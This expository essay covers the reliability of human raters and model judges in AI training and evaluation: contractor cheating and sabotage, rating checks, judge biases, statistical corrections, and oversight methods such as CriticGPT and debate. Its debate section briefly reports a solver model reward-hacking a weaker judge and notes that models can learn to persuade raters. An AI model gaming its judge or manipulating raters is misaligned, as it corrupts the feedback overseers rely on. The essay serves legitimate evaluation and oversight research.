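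Some raters have a chatbot do the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said companies had dismissed contractors for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had "just needed a little boost" and had found no joy in the job.

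When a contractor uses a language model to produce a rating, the model's judgement is recorded as a person's. The developer may then use that rating to check a model judge, and the two could agree because the same kind of system produced both. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

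A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they had deliberately sabotaged ratings, either by choosing responses at random or by picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

Doubts about human ratings are partly justified. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two responses 75 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of raters chose at random instead, the overall rate would fall to 73.75 per cent. If that 5 per cent always chose the worse response, it would fall to 71.25 per cent, a drop three times as large. In either case, raters would still choose the better response most of the time. But if only one person judges each pair, there are no other raters to outvote a saboteur, so all of the saboteur's choices go into the training data.

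### Catching careless and dishonest ratings

One safeguard is to hide test items with known answers among the real ones. In *RoFT* (2020), 200 crowd workers read passages and tried to identify where a machine had taken over from a human writer. In 10 per cent of the tasks, the text told them which answer to select. About a quarter of the workers failed this check, and removing their work reduced the dataset from 3,244 ratings to 1,848. Such items can catch a lot of careless work, at least on an open crowdsourcing site. They are less likely to catch a worker who pastes everything into a chatbot, because the chatbot can follow the instruction.

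A developer can also repeat items to check whether raters give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answer. In their example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeated comparisons, someone choosing at random would match their own earlier answers about 10 times, and would have only about a 2 per cent chance of matching 15 or more. But a saboteur who always picked the worse response would be perfectly consistent, and so would Ben, with his mistaken idea of "helpful". Test items with known answers should expose the saboteur, and might expose Ben if the answer to one of them depended on the meaning of that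 word.

Second reviewers can look for patterns that automatic checks miss. According to one document that Cox obtained, reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work may not use AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for translation. They look for repetitive wording, AI-like punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern without telling the contractor which signs they noticed. This secrecy makes cheating harder to hide, but it also leaves honest contractors who write tidily and work fast less able to answer a false accusation.

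Reviewers can also settle honest disagreements, as the third doctor did in the HealthBench study. But a developer learns less from agreement that people reach by discussion than from agreement they reach separately. An earlier round of the study of research forecasts used reconciled labels, and the results changed greatly when eight people rated the items independently.

### Specialists and clearer guides

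Specialists are the natural remedy when raters don't know the subject, but they don't always agree, as the HealthBench doctors showed. They may also apply the wrong standard for the purpose. *measure your rater reliability* warns that experts judging search results can be far more nit-picky than real users, while people who know little about a subject tend to accept most results as relevant. According to Coyne, expertise is a good reason to prefer a rater for questions of fact, but not for finding out what the public likes.

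The best evidence that clearer guidance helps comes from the Skywork experiments. Annotators' work improved the reward model more when they had a description of the task and of what the user probably wanted. The full protocol improved it further, but that gain came from the search and AI tools as well as the instructions. The experiments measured the effect on a trained reward model, which is more useful than knowing whether a new guide makes raters agree.

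A guide can also raise kappa without improving the ratings, for instance by telling everyone to prefer the warmer response.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing broad terms such as "high quality" with separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If raters have to give an overall verdict, the guide can tell them which quality to prioritise. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option. In opinion surveys, adding "I don't know" greatly changes the distribution of answers, which suggests that many people would otherwise have made something up. As with ties, some raters may choose "unsure" to avoid reading, so the developer has to monitor how often they do.

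### How many raters are enough?

Even careful raters with a good guide will sometimes disagree. If 60 per cent of all potential raters prefer the shorter answer, a panel of five will favour the longer one about 32 per cent of the time. With 11 raters, the risk falls to about 25 per cent, but the extra ratings cost money that the developer could spend on new items.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology in *Forest vs Tree*. They built a simulator from existing datasets in which several people had rated each item, including ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. It generated human ratings and the outputs of two models, the first following the same distribution as the human ratings and the second deliberately made to differ slightly. They varied the number of items and raters per item to see when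 a test would reliably identify the first model as better.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. In every dataset they studied, at least one way of scoring the models gave a reliable result with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total. Getting a reliable result with the fewest ratings almost always required more than ten raters per item.

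The right number of raters per item depends on what the developer wants to measure. To test whether a model matches the majority's verdict, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. More raters help when testing whether the model reflects the range of opinion. Korn and Welty compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people can each try one meal, which gives a good idea of the restaurant as a whole, or 20 people can each try the same 50 meals, which reveals more about particular dishes.

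These simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, but in practice the same person rates many items. A rater who misunderstands "helpful" will carry that mistake into every response they rate. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked individual raters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, and found that the earlier approach had made results look more certain than they were. In a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, one measure of the spread of opinion now worked best with 100 raters per conversation instead of 40, for the same total of 1,000 ratings. For the toxic comments, a reliable comparison based on majority verdicts needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500, though one rater per comment was still best.

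If a hundred people rate each conversation, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a difference between two simulated models, but it can't cover much of what people ask an assistant. The studies also concern tests that compare models. They don't establish how many people should judge each pair in a training set, where each extra rating of one pair leaves fewer ratings for new pairs.

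Adding raters helps little if the developer keeps only the majority label. A 6-4 vote and a 10-0 vote would both be recorded as "toxic", which hides how much the raters disagreed. Keeping the spread of votes preserves that information, but it also keeps the ratings of people who were guessing. A developer who wants to keep Carla's considered objection and drop the score of 10 for "Hi there!" has to store every rating separately, with an anonymous identifier for each rater, and ask some questions twice. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluation datasets usually lack such identifiers.

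## How far can model judges be trusted, and how are their errors corrected?

Asking a model judge for a second verdict does little to remove its biases, because it will usually repeat them. Researchers look for these biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as which response comes first, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of using a model as a judge, across five models. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. The judges compared 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had also compared, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Soumik built another 375 pairs to isolate particular biases. In most of these, the two responses were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge would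 call a tie.

The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the response with a certain feature, minus the share in which it picked the other. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the response with the feature, and 0 means it chose each kind equally often.

| Judge | Bias towards longer responses | Bias towards formatted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
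| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

### Order, length and formatting

To test for order bias, Soumik showed the five judges two identical responses. None had a bias score above 0.04, although earlier studies had found large effects. But Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges tended to choose response A whatever it contained.

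A model judge with no overall preference for the first or second response can still change its verdict when the order is swapped. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on English pairs. The model chose the better response only 7 percentage points more often when that response came first, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for 63 per cent of pairs.

The usual correction is to run each comparison in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of runs. On MT-Bench, it raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people from 63.5 to 68.2 per cent, while the other judges gained 3 points or less. On LLMBar, it made all five judges less accurate, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent. One answer is always better in LLMBar, so every tie counts as a mistake. A developer whose comparisons also always have a better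 answer might do better to have a person judge the pairs on which the two runs disagree.

To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. Llama and both Gemini models preferred the padded version. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a difference of only six pairs, which could be chance. In another 25 pairs, one response was a complete answer and the other was the same answer with the end cut off. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. A blanket penalty for length would therefore mark down some answers that deserved to win.

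These measurements are easy to get wrong. Soumik's original analysis confused the longer response with the one in position A, though the two were the same in only 34 of the 50 pairs. The table gives the corrected figures, but one of the paper's summary claims is still that every judge prefers concise answers. None of the corrections Soumik tried reduced length bias in all the judges. A developer can instead adjust the results afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 with a statistical method that estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long.

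Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five model judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and bold type to plain prose with the same content. Some of that preference could reflect a real gain in readability, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for the four models. The gap is wide, though two people are a small sample. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik also recommends removing formatting before the judge sees the responses.

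### Which corrections helped

In the most successful method on MT-Bench, the judge reasoned in writing, scored each response on five criteria and gave a verdict, then repeated the process with the responses in reverse order. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference label for this method, for a minimal prompt and for written reasoning alone.

| Judge | MT-Bench, minimal | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, minimal | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
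|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

With 20 combinations of judge and method on MT-Bench, a few would look helpful by chance. Claude's two gains and Gemini Flash's gain with the combined method remain after a correction for this. Soumik counts two surviving gains in some passages and three in others, but the reported p-values support three. The five criteria alone made little difference on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points.

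Written reasoning is the safer choice for an untested judge because it never made results worse in the table. The combined method improved some judges more than written reasoning did, but made others worse on LLMBar, again because of ties. Using the combined method, Gemini Flash achieved the highest agreement on MT-Bench at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, roughly a fifteenth of what Claude cost.

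### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and chooses its own 70 per cent of the time. The verdicts alone can't show whether this is favouritism or whether its answers were better that often.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven model judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions with verifiable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Much of the strong judges' preference for their own answers was justified. In mathematics, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. But on the few problems where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time.

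Even the 86 per cent doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. It then measures how much less often the judge chose that answer over the correct one than it had chosen its own.

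Qwen2.5 72B shows how this works. On general-knowledge questions that it had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average probability of 62 per cent. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent, so only the remaining 19 points count as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods measured to the judges' difficulty with the questions. That average covers very different judges. Many small models had no self-preference left, and some favoured other models' mistakes over their own, while several of the largest kept a clear bias. (The figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 50 questions.)

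When no program can check the answers, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent "gold" judgements from the judge's own scores and counts only the excess as bias. It also reports that rewriting the responses in a single style reduces self-preference. But the gold judgements can come from other models, and any bias they share would distort the result.

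In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten recent models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

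That figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the sets. On every quality, at least 81 per cent of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. With them included, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, though a further analysis that let this vary between judges found no significant effect. The design also removes one suspected cause of self-preference, that judges may score text higher when it is predictable to them, as their own usually is. The study therefore can't rule out self-preference in ordinary prose.

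Judges may also favour related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. Even after the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, all 12 favoured their own captions, and some models in the LLaVA family favoured captions from others in that family. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different developer, although developers often use a model from the same family in release audits, as discussed in a later section.

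### Labels that name the author

A label saying who chose a set can affect a judge's score more than who actually chose it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. They paired sets that the judge had scored about equally without labels. Scores averaged 4.9 for sets labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 for sets labelled as another model's, while who had really chosen the set made almost no difference. All ten judges favoured the sets labelled as their own.

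A developer can remove this bias by hiding who wrote each response and any sentence in which a model names itself. The developer also needs to hide brand names. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study of three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

### Other languages and long transcripts

KC made test pairs in four languages by damaging good answers, for instance by removing sentences, changing numbers or adding repetition. The intact answer is always better, so nobody has to label the pairs. The small Qwen judge chose the intact answer 83.5 per cent of the time in Hindi, 81.5 in English, 77 in Arabic and 66 in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. It preferred the answer with added repetition in 3 of 40 English verdicts and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

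These figures come from one compressed model and ten original answers per language, so they are weak evidence about stronger judges. But they show that a judge can pass a test in English and still be unfit for another language. KC recommends that answers in languages where a judge is weak go to a stronger judge or to people.

The same method could test how well judges read transcripts of agents, systems that work through many steps and use tools such as search engines. KC proposes nine kinds of damage, including a wrong instruction to a tool, an invented tool call, a missing step and a padded transcript, but reports no results for them. A developer could plant such faults in its own long transcripts and count how many the judge catches, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

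### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers often justify a judge by how often it agrees with people. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench more than 80 per cent of the time, which helped make model judges popular. But a judge can also agree with people when they are wrong. A judge that chose the flattering response about the houseplant business would agree perfectly with the five raters who wrongly chose it.

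High agreement can also come from easy items. Suppose one answer is obviously better in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that gets those right and guesses on the other 20 will agree with people about 90 per cent of the time. If a developer then uses the judge to choose between two nearly equal versions of an assistant, most pairs may be as hard to separate as those 20, and its verdicts would be little better than chance.

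Unreliable human labels make a model judge's agreement with them harder to interpret, because a judge that copied the raters' errors would score higher than one that made no errors.

A more direct test of validity is to remove the evidence that a judge needs. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges that score answers to questions about images. They replaced the image with a black rectangle, so the judge could not check the answer. A judge that relied on the image should have lowered its score sharply. Gemini 3 Pro deducted 91 per cent of the points it could have, Claude Opus 4.5 deducted 68 per cent and GPT-5.1 only 19 per cent. At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that first scored 10 out of 10 would still get about 8.3. These judges may have agreed well with people on the original questions, because a plausible answer is often correct.

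### Correcting the number of faults

Even a good judge can give a misleading count when faults are rare. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 3 per cent of them as faulty. From earlier tests, the developer knows that the judge catches 80 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean transcripts. The true rate is then

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0128

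or about 1.3 per cent. The subtraction on top removes the flags that the judge would raise if every transcript were clean. The division allows for the faults it misses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 103 | 25 | 128 |
| Clean | 197 | 9,675 | 9,872 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the judge's 300 flags are correct. The judge rarely flags a clean transcript, but there are 77 times as many clean transcripts as faulty ones. People could throw out the false alarms by reviewing every flag, but they would not find the 25 faults that the judge missed.

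Raw counts can also distort comparisons between versions. If the judge flagged 2.5 per cent of the next version's transcripts, flags would have fallen by a sixth, but with the same error rates, the true rate would have halved, to about 0.6 per cent.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for model failures and assumes that the judge flags faulty transcripts more often than clean ones.

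The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If it were 1 per cent instead of 2, the true fault rate would be 2.5 per cent, and if it were 3 per cent there might be no faults at all. If the developer had estimated the 2 per cent from 500 clean transcripts, sampling error alone would leave a true fault rate anywhere from 0 to about 2.8 per cent. With 5,000 clean transcripts, the range would narrow to roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Running the judge on more transcripts wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge's error rates.

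Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. They also show that the raw figure can be too high or too low. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 per cent, and understates it above that. But they treat human labels as the truth and assume any disagreements have already been settled, so the correction can only bring the estimate into line with those labels.

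The correction can fail when a developer compares two models using the same error rates for the judge. Measuring those rates once and using them for every model saves a lot of labelling, but the judge may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on a set of difficult exam questions. In biology, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other, and one comparison that used shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The risk is greatest with a weak judge, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every error. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing any rates.

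### Combining a few human labels with many machine scores

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels in another way. Suppose people check a random 500 of the 10,000 transcripts and find faults in 8, or 1.6 per cent. The judge flagged 17 of the same 500, or 3.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of the full set. The sample therefore has slightly more flags than usual, and probably slightly more faults, so the estimate should come down a little:

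estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

λ sets how much weight the judge's verdicts get. At 0, the developer ignores the judge and reports 1.6 per cent. At 1, the estimate is 1.6 + (3.0 − 3.4) = 1.2 per cent. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For this judge, the best value is about 0.34, which gives roughly 1.5 per cent. With λ at 1, the judge's many false alarms would make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

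As long as the sample is random, the judge's bias affects both of its rates equally and cancels out. In this example, the judge makes the estimate only a little more precise. It shrinks the margin of error by about 14 per cent, as much as if people had checked a third more transcripts, but the margin is still nearly 0.9 percentage points either way. A developer who needs to know the rate of a rare fault accurately still needs thousands of human labels.

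*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, reports gains of a similar size on real data. The judge's verdicts alone gave the narrowest margin of error, but the resulting estimate was off by about 13 percentage points. Combining the verdicts with human labels removed this bias and gave margins of error 16 to 20 per cent narrower than the labels alone.

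Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts. In Fiedler's own simulations, PPI++ also held up better with weak judges. However, it generally requires people to label a new sample for every model. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains accurate when the proportion of faults differs between the new transcripts and the labelled ones, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. A developer that has just trained a new model can't assume that those rates will stay the same, because the model's remaining faults may be the hardest to see.

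### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several different models can also reduce errors. Suppose each judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a panel of five is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 only about 2 per cent. But suppose a third of each judge's errors come from cases that every judge gets wrong, such as a confident answer with a hidden mistake. The panel of 25 is then wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and adding more judges won't reduce that.

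The benefit of a panel therefore depends on how the judges differ. In Soumik's study, Llama and the Gemini models preferred longer responses while Claude and GPT-4o did not, so a mixed panel should have less length bias than Llama alone. But four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted text, so a majority vote would usually prefer it too. Running one model three times would remove only its random variation.

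Panels are better suited to reducing self-preference, because each judge favours a different model. Koyama and colleagues report that a weighted combination of their captioning judges reduced the bias while still matching human judgements well. They chose the members and weights by how well they predicted scores, which requires some trusted scores. A panel drawn mostly from one family would reduce the bias less, since its members may favour one another's outputs.

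Soumik cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of different models made evaluation more reliable, but also work by Ma and colleagues in which adding perspectives sometimes amplified a bias. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a panel is right, and a developer who sends only split votes to people will miss the errors that all the judges share. If people also checked a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, the developer could estimate how common those errors are, at least where people can recognise them.

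## Can people judge work that is too hard for them to check?

Any rater could check the honest response about the houseplant business, because it depends on one subtraction. Suppose the owner later has an assistant work through her accounts for six hours and write a program that calculates her tax. A rater with half an hour can see that the program runs, the code is tidy and the summary sounds confident. Checking whether the program applies the right tax rules could take days, so the rating will mostly reflect how the work looks.

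Even experienced reviewers can find work too hard to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed short pieces of code by ChatGPT. They spent about 50 minutes on each one and still sometimes lacked the knowledge needed to judge it, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most of these methods try to give the rater an easier question to answer.

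### Smaller questions and search tools

One approach is to divide a statement into parts that are easy to check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's assistant. Their fact-checking model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and picks out quotations. It then explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives verdicts on the individual claims and the whole sentence.

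The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, with about 70 raters in each, and analysed the sentences where the model was least sure of its verdict. Search results alone made no clear difference, but adding the selected quotations did. The raters given these quotations couldn't see the model's verdict. When it was right, their accuracy was 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters.

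Looking things up can also mislead people. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online, some with research guidance from GPT-4. Participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones, whether or not they had this guidance.

People who check a task part by part also miss faults that no single part contains. For example, every sentence of a medical answer can be true while the answer omits a warning the patient needed.

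Specialists can each judge the part of a question that falls within their field. A cardiologist may not know which of four diagnoses is right, but may be able to rule out the heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial answers. In a simple case, a specialist rules out one of the three wrong diagnoses at random. A wrong answer from the model will then match the excluded diagnosis a third of the time, so if specialists rule out 10 per cent of the model's answers, about 30 per cent are wrong. Multiplying by three also triples the sampling error, so the method needs many labels.

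People can also judge someone else's judgement. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 32 people worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. In a third stage, people also read two of these critiques before answering. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66 per cent in the first stage to 83 in the second and 91 in the third. But each third-stage answer drew on the work of five people, and a majority vote among five direct answers would have scored 82 per cent. On the other four sets, the third stage's advantage over such a vote ranged from 1.6 points, equivalent to one question, to 5.1 points.

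The researchers then used questions that were too hard for most participants. In mathematics, people scored 44 per cent alone and a Qwen model scored 63. People who read two of the model's answers scored 69, and those who also read its critiques scored 70. Another layer of critique lowered the score to 66. Critiques helped more on an English test with a smaller model, raising accuracy from 59 to 67 per cent, but the extra layer again did not help.

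### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques for raters. This model, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer, quotes passages that may contain errors and comments on them. Most of its training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
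2. The contractor checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers didn't enforce this strictly.)
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and the description from step 1.
4. A reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the critic.

Planting the bug makes the critiques much easier to rate, because the contractor already knows what a good one should mention.

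CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on these bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters had already spotted all of the errors in this second set, so it left out any that people had missed.

In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided people, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false claims. OpenAI reports that another contractor preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted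 ones more than 60 per cent of the time.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one that could lead a rater to mark down correct code. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged, and the critique may have influenced the second rater.

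The study by McAleese and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. It used short, self-contained code, whereas an agent that works for hours may spread one mistake over many files. They also didn't test whether assisted ratings produce a better assistant, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Two models argue before a judge

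A rater who can't verify a critique has to trust it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The method relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human judges. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges gave one answer before the arguments and another after them.

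| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 100 questions on ten little-known scientific and technological developments |
| Judges | 68 people, in 448 debate and 448 adviser sessions | 507 people across five conditions |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with sources to cite | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Format | Three rounds, in which judges could ask questions | A transcript with three short turns for each side |
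| Accuracy with debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Accuracy with one adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, but the single adviser didn't. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent with debate. Debate's advantage was much smaller among sceptics and could have been due to chance. Judges were overconfident after both methods.

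Some of the larger gain in the second experiment may be a recovery from an unlucky start, because the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. However, another group who read debates before a discussion improved from 52 to 63 per cent. That gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes luck a less likely explanation for both results.

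Carro and colleagues found that combining individual judgements improved accuracy, while discussion among the judges after a debate did not. When they grouped the judgements and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume a method that helps human judges will also help small model judges.

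Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

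Debate can also supply a reward signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solved mathematics problems, a critic argued against it, and a weaker model judge decided. Without the critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas with it the judge held up throughout training. The researchers caution that the critic can learn to exploit the judge too, unless the training is carefully balanced. (Models can also learn to persuade human raters, which the next section covers.)

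### When raters see the model's answer first

Many developers and their suppliers use a simpler arrangement, in which a model drafts the rating and a person reviews it. A commentary in the Hindustan Times warns that reviewers can end up approving these drafts without properly checking them. It describes an unnamed experiment from the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the details match those in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025).

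Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 people and planned the analysis in advance. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, using 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked unaided. Three others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

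People with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for the unaided group, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions had helped. They reported more confidence in their answers. A majority of unaided raters chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81 to 87 per cent among raters with suggestions. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

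Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a suggestion they have seen, and it makes the assisting model look more accurate. Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 50 of 100 labels. If they see its labels first and accept 60 per cent of those they would otherwise have rejected, they will agree on 80. A developer who treats the reviewed labels as the truth will report that the model is 80 per cent accurate, although its labels haven't changed.

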